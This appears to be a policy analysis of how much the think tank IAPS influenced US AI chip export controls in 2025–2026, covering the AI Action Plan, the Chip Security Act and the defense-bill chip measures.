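In 2025 and 2026, several ideas that IAPS had recommended appeared in a White House plan, in bills before Congress and in BIS rules. Officials may have taken them from the institute, taken them from someone else, or thought of them independently after looking at the same smuggling cases. Some of the institute's advice is private, so outsiders have to judge its influence from documents, dates and what officials say about their sources.

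### Four grades of evidence

Public evidence of a think tank's influence comes in four grades, from strongest to weakest:

- Citation: an official text, such as a committee report, names the institute's work as a source.
- Acknowledgment: an official says that the government used the work.
- Match: an official text contains a proposal that the institute had already published.
- Shared subject: the official text and the institute's work address the same problem, but the remedies differ or are too general to compare.

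These grades do not show what would have happened without the institute. A committee might cite an IAPS estimate in support of a bill it had already decided to pass, and a researcher might change an official's mind in a meeting that nobody records. If Congress had a 60% chance of requiring location checks without IAPS's work and a 65% chance with it, the institute would deserve credit for raising the chance by five percentage points, even if the law copied its wording exactly.

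A match is better evidence when the detail is unusual. Suppose there is a 20% chance, before anyone compares the texts, that the drafters of a bill used a particular paper. Perhaps 90% of drafters who had read it would include a popular idea, such as checking where chips are, but 60% of other drafters would include it too. Finding the idea in the bill raises the chance only to 27%:

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27

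If 60% of drafters who had read the paper would include a rarer detail, compared with 20% of other drafters, finding that detail raises the chance that the drafter had read the paper to 43%. These numbers are invented, but they show why even a fairly distinctive match can leave the question open.

Bills almost never cite the research behind them, so references to it are more likely to appear in committee reports, hearing records and members' letters. Acknowledgments are also uncommon. The clearest one in this field is in BIS's announcement of its remote-access rule, which credits the Treasury and the National Security Council.

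### The AI Action Plan

In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. IAPS submitted its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) on March 14, and the administration published the plan on July 23. IAPS let the government reuse its suggestions "without attribution", in an evidently standard sentence that the Institute for Progress also used in its submission. Because the government did not have to credit IAPS, the lack of a credit in the plan is weak evidence against IAPS's influence.

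The table compares the institute's main requests on chips and data centers with the Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

| What IAPS requested in March | What the July plan contains | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A feasibility study of delay-based location verification, as part of work with industry on hardware security | Commerce, OSTP and the National Security Council to explore location verification with industry | Match |
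| A task force on chip diversion, led by BIS and including intelligence, justice and other departments | A new enforcement effort led by Commerce, with intelligence officials | Match |
| Intelligence agencies to map smuggling networks and weak points in chip distribution | Monitoring of places where chips are being diverted, followed by more end-use checks there | Partial match |
| NIST security standards for model weights | Standards for high-security AI data centers, with NIST among the agencies responsible | Partial match |
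| A pilot chip registry at BIS | Not among the enforcement actions | None |
| Rewards for whistleblowers, paid from penalties | Not among the enforcement actions | None |
| Export controls on Nvidia's H20 | Not among the enforcement actions | None |
| A revised AI Diffusion Framework | Not among the enforcement actions | None |

The administration took up the suggestions that required the least commitment. Commerce could "explore" location checks for years without deciding anything, whereas a feasibility study has to end with a finding. A registry or a reward program would have needed staff, rules and probably money from Congress.

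The plan was more specific than the institute's submission about end-use checks. The administration wanted more of them in countries with a high risk of diversion, especially where BIS had no export control officer. It also proposed new controls on components of chipmaking machines, which IAPS had not mentioned in its submission.

The two texts overlap in other ways. IAPS wanted a center at NIST to test leading AI models for national security risks, and the plan gave similar work to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. IAPS also wanted the government to share information about threats with AI developers, and the plan called for a center to circulate such warnings among operators of critical infrastructure. Both ideas were common in Washington by then, so the overlap is weak evidence of who influenced whom.

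The most interesting match is on location verification, because IAPS had published a paper on it in April 2024. But the Institute for Progress (2025) made a related proposal the day after IAPS sent its submission. The Institute for Progress was worried about a license exception that allowed a foreign company to receive up to 1,700 chips like the H100, with no limit for the country as a whole. A smuggler with 60 shell companies could use the exception to order about 100,000 chips.

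The Institute for Progress suggested a much lower limit in countries suspected of being smuggling hotspots, but a buyer there could still get 1,700 chips if the chips had features such as geolocation. This was more definite than a feasibility study because it gave chip companies an immediate reason to add such features. The plan's wording is vaguer and fits either submission.

Like IAPS, the Institute for Progress also asked for controls on the H20, which it said was 20% faster than an H100 at running trained models, and for a fund to reward whistleblowers. Its submission is weak evidence that the ideas had a source independent of IAPS, because Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress had written about chip security features with Onni Aarne of IAPS. It is easier to argue that a small group of researchers at IAPS, CNAS and the Institute for Progress influenced the plan than to credit any one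 of the three.

Congress is another possible source. Members of both houses had introduced bills on chip location in May 2025, two months before the plan appeared, and Export Compliance Daily (2025) mentioned the effort in its report on the plan. An official looking for a proposal with support in both parties could have learned of the bills from the news.

Location checks also suited what the administration already wanted. According to CNAS (2025), Trump's approach put less weight on restriction than Biden's and actively promoted American AI technology abroad. An official who wants to sell more chips in the Gulf has good reason to support checks that show whether the chips stay there. IAPS had argued in March that such features could let companies export to riskier places such as the Middle East. This argument may have persuaded someone in the White House, or IAPS may have correctly guessed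 which arguments the White House would like.

### How the Chip Security Act changed

The *Chip Security Act* (2025) was introduced in the U.S. Senate on May 8, 2025. Eight House members from both parties introduced their version a week later. The House bill would have required companies such as Nvidia to build location verification into their chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

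The sponsors of the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) justified the bill much as CNAS and IAPS had justified the technology. They wrote in its findings that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. Aarne and his co-authors had proposed such an exchange in January 2024. The match is fairly good, since sponsors concerned only with smuggling would not have needed to mention larger exports.

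The bill then became less strict about how companies would have to check on their chips.

| Version | What the chip would need | Deadline after enactment |
|---|---|---|
| As introduced, May 2025 | Technology to verify its location | 180 days |
| Proposed amendment, August 2025 | A security mechanism that permits location verification | One year |
| House committee text, March 2026 | A mechanism that reliably shows whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip | One year |
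| Proposed defense-bill amendment, June 2026 | The same, as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it | One year |

A July 2025 draft substitute, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, already counted on-site audits and companies' certifications as security mechanisms. The amendment text published that August (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) still required a mechanism that "permits location verification". By March 2026 this requirement was gone, and the Commerce Department could choose among audits, attestations that every chip is accounted for, timed location signals and other methods.

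The change made the idea in IAPS's 2024 paper optional. Commerce could satisfy the law by accepting periodic inventories from every exporter's customers, although it could also demand location signals where smuggling is common. The June 2026 version let Commerce set different requirements for different regions and companies. That flexibility is sensible if officials use it to be strict with unknown resellers in Malaysia, but under pressure from industry they could also use it to choose the easiest method everywhere.

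Bill Huizenga, the Republican who leads the House bill, filed *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* in late June (Huizenga, 2026). Under the amendment, an attestation would have to come from an American-headquartered company, one of its subsidiaries or another organization that Commerce considers reliable. The American companies would have to show that they kept continuous and secure control of the chips. A large American cloud provider could probably do this easily for its own data centers abroad, so it might never need to install location software.

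Three passages in the amendment resemble the institute's work. One defines a location check as a signal exchanged with a "trusted landmark server", the arrangement Asher Brass Gershovich and Aarne described in 2024. Another would let Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and current user, much like the registry IAPS researchers had recommended since 2023. A third says the law does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware for a location check, which fits IAPS's view that software would be enough.

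The landmark server is the strongest of these matches because it is the most technical, but it isn't conclusive. Network researchers had used the same method for about 20 years, and a congressional aide could have learned of it from any of them. CNAS, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had also written about chip location. Bill Foster, the bill's Democratic co-leader, has designed chips himself and probably didn't need a think tank to explain how a timed signal works.

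The July 2025 draft already included audits, and Erich Grunewald and Aarne's paper on private export auditors came out in 2026. The paper therefore can't have put audits into the bill, though earlier private advice might have. It is at least as likely that the researchers saw what Congress was considering and worked out how to do it well. That work is useful and may affect how BIS eventually carries out the law, but it would not mean that IAPS originated the policy.

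The bill does not require random inspections, one of the most important parts of Grunewald and Aarne's proposal. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the inspections need only be "periodic". Grunewald and Aarne wanted random visits because a company that knows when an inspector is coming can borrow servers or hide evidence. Rehman has no legal background but is right about the text. Commerce could still require random inspections in its regulations.

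Rehman also objects to the deadlines. If the law took effect in late December 2026 on the June amendment's terms, Commerce's first report to Congress would be due in July 2027, draft regulations in September and a final rule by the end of that year. Commerce would have until the end of 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more years to require them, so serious protection against tampering might not be compulsory until the end of 2030. IAPS had estimated that a basic system could be ready in six months.

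### The committee vote

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In the same article, Huizenga said the bill directly supported the administration's AI Action Plan.

That acknowledgment is weak evidence of where the bill came from, because Huizenga had introduced it two months before the plan existed. As a Republican who wanted a Republican president to sign the bill, he had good reason to describe it as the president's idea, and citing IAPS would have been much less useful to him.

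Outside events probably did more than any report to get the bill through committee. The Justice Department had charged Supermicro's co-founder a week earlier, and Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the indictment gave the effort new urgency. The day before the vote, the advocacy group FDD Action also urged members to support the bill in its *Action Alert* (2026).

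A unanimous vote also makes it unlikely that any one group was decisive at that stage. If IAPS made a difference, it was probably earlier, when a few people were deciding whether a bill on smuggling should deal with chip location. Without the institute, Congress would still have had the smuggling cases, the CNAS reports and Foster's technical knowledge, so it would probably have produced a similar bill, though perhaps later or with less detail about how to check chips' locations.

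### The whistleblower bill

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people who report export violations a share of the resulting penalties. IAPS asked for such a program in a single line of its March 2025 submission. The Institute for Progress made a more detailed proposal for a fund modeled on the one at the Securities and Exchange Commission. It also proposed letting private citizens sue violators and keep part of the penalty, as they can when someone defrauds the government.

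The bill also follows the SEC model, which both institutes wanted. But Congress had created the SEC's program itself and could easily copy it, so the resemblance is weak evidence that either institute was the source.

IAPS's later brief on the bill allows a better test of the institute's influence. The sponsors had already settled on the main idea when IAPS suggested specific edits, including a change to a single word in one subsection. The Senate has since passed the bill with an amendment. If the amended text contains several of these edits, especially the one-word change, that would be much stronger evidence of influence than the existence of a reward program, because someone else is unlikely to have made the same small change independently.

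Even then, the edits would show that IAPS had improved a bill, and the sponsors might well have passed it without those edits. Such help can still matter if it keeps the fund from running short, because an informant who isn't paid is unlikely to recommend the program to others.

Other bills merely share a subject with the institute's work. On April 22, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill to station more BIS export control officers in foreign regions (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Grunewald had complained that one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. But the Action Plan had also mentioned countries without an officer, and it takes little research to conclude that one person can't inspect a region that large. The committee also voted 44 to 0 for each of two bills on how BIS resolves disputes with other departments and considers changes to the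 Entity List.

### Decisions that went the other way

IAPS made dozens of recommendations in its March 2025 submission, and some would have resembled government policy by chance. The recommendations that the government did not adopt are therefore also evidence about IAPS's influence, because counting only the matches would make almost any busy think tank look influential.

In March 2025, IAPS asked the Trump administration to keep the AI Diffusion Framework but give countries clear criteria for joining its top tier, such as improving their own enforcement of export controls. The administration withdrew the framework two months later.

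The Action Plan did keep a related idea, that allies should follow American controls and not "backfill", meaning sell adversaries what American companies may not. Countries that backfilled could face tariffs or wider use of the foreign direct product rule. IAPS had also wanted to pressure allies, but mainly to stop American chips from leaking out of their territory.

The H200 decision was a clearer defeat for IAPS, since BIS approved nearly as many chips as IAPS had warned it might. Few of them arrived, largely because of Beijing's actions, so IAPS can't take credit for the low number.

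Congress was more receptive than the administration. Eight days after BIS released the H200 policy, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a chip-export bill by its chairman, Brian Mast. Roll Call (2026) noted that the bill had a prominent opponent in the White House. The institute's position on chips evidently had many supporters on the committee, but the officials who issued export licenses disagreed with it.

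Commerce was also slow to take enforcement measures the administration had endorsed. In July 2025 the White House told the department to explore location verification, but in December 2026 Congress was still negotiating whether to require any tracking. The long-expected rule on remote access appeared only in November. Prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed by then, 17 months after BIS agents visited the company.

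A staff shortage may explain some of this delay, and IAPS has a remedy for that. But it doesn't explain why the same department found time to process applications to sell millions of chips to China. If officials delayed a crackdown because they wanted good relations with Beijing or Nvidia, a better technical report would not have changed their minds. Senators have become impatient too. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, from the site that published Faisal (2026), reports a Senate vote to subpoena Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he skips a December 17 hearing on Nvidia chips in China.

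### The defense bill

Supporters of tighter controls tried to get around the administration's reluctance through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets defense policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so a measure in it is much more likely to become law than a separate bill.

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put three export-control measures into the bill for fiscal 2027. Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Faisal describes the measures as they stood in early December:

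| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, restrict remote access by Chinese AI companies, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad |
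| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of advanced chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, with 150 days for allies to align their own controls |

Together, these measures touch on all four requests in Cassia King's IAPS memo on securing advanced chips. The resemblance is closer than any in the Action Plan, but the dates again make it hard to credit the memo. King discussed H200 licenses, so IAPS must have published the memo after President Trump announced H200 sales in December 2025, when the Chip Security Act was already seven months old. King may have been gathering support for proposals that were before Congress.

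The H200 measure is also milder than the institute's position. Congress would have 30 days to block a license, but if it did nothing, BIS could still approve sales case by case. Blocking even one license would require lawmakers to agree quickly on a subject most of them rarely deal with.

Industry and its allies had several objections to the package. The Semiconductor Industry Association had questioned whether tracking was feasible, and Foster answered that Nvidia had privately told him it was. Newsroom America describes timed location signals as the toughest of the bill's options, so a company that found them impractical could ask Commerce to accept inspections or attestations instead. By allowing these alternatives, the sponsors had weakened the bill but met much of the objection about feasibility.

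Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, wanted Congress to leave out the chip measures to avoid harming the American AI chip industry. Huizenga's June amendment would address this concern by making Commerce compare American chips with foreign ones every year and allowing it to waive the requirements. Commerce would first have to find that the requirements placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had not dealt with the foreign competition. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice, with figures to support the decision.

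In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Mast argued that a country exporting advanced AI chips needs confidence that the Chinese military won't get them. That is a reasonable reply to companies that want to keep exporting, since a major scandal could lead to much broader bans, but it doesn't show that the bill's checks would work.

Toolmakers won a concession in the negotiated text of the MATCH Act, which would require companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned the work. ASML had a strong reason to ask for the change, because it expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

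As the bill advanced, Nvidia announced on November 30 that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its previously optional monitoring software, which can track processors for US government audits. The announcement came too late to prevent a law, but it suggests that with smuggling in the news and senators demanding answers, some tracking might have spread without the Chip Security Act, at least among buyers that Nvidia deals with directly.

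Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle in the negotiations. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the chip measures in the defense bill. On December 3, 2026, Scott signaled his support for the measures for the first time, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported. Jensen Huang testified to Scott's committee shortly afterward.

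At that hearing Jim Banks, the Republican senator behind the AI Overwatch Act, reminded Huang of the defeat of a similar measure, the Gain AI Act. In 2025 Nvidia had lobbied, with White House support, to remove it from that year's defense bill. Banks said that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against him, and that Huang now claimed to be in favor.

As of December 4, 2026, the three measures were not yet law. Negotiators expected to release the text of the defense bill within days. Both houses would then have to pass it, and President Trump would have to sign it. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act was not one of the three, so unless negotiators added it to the defense bill, the House would have to pass it separately before the current Congress ended in January 2027.
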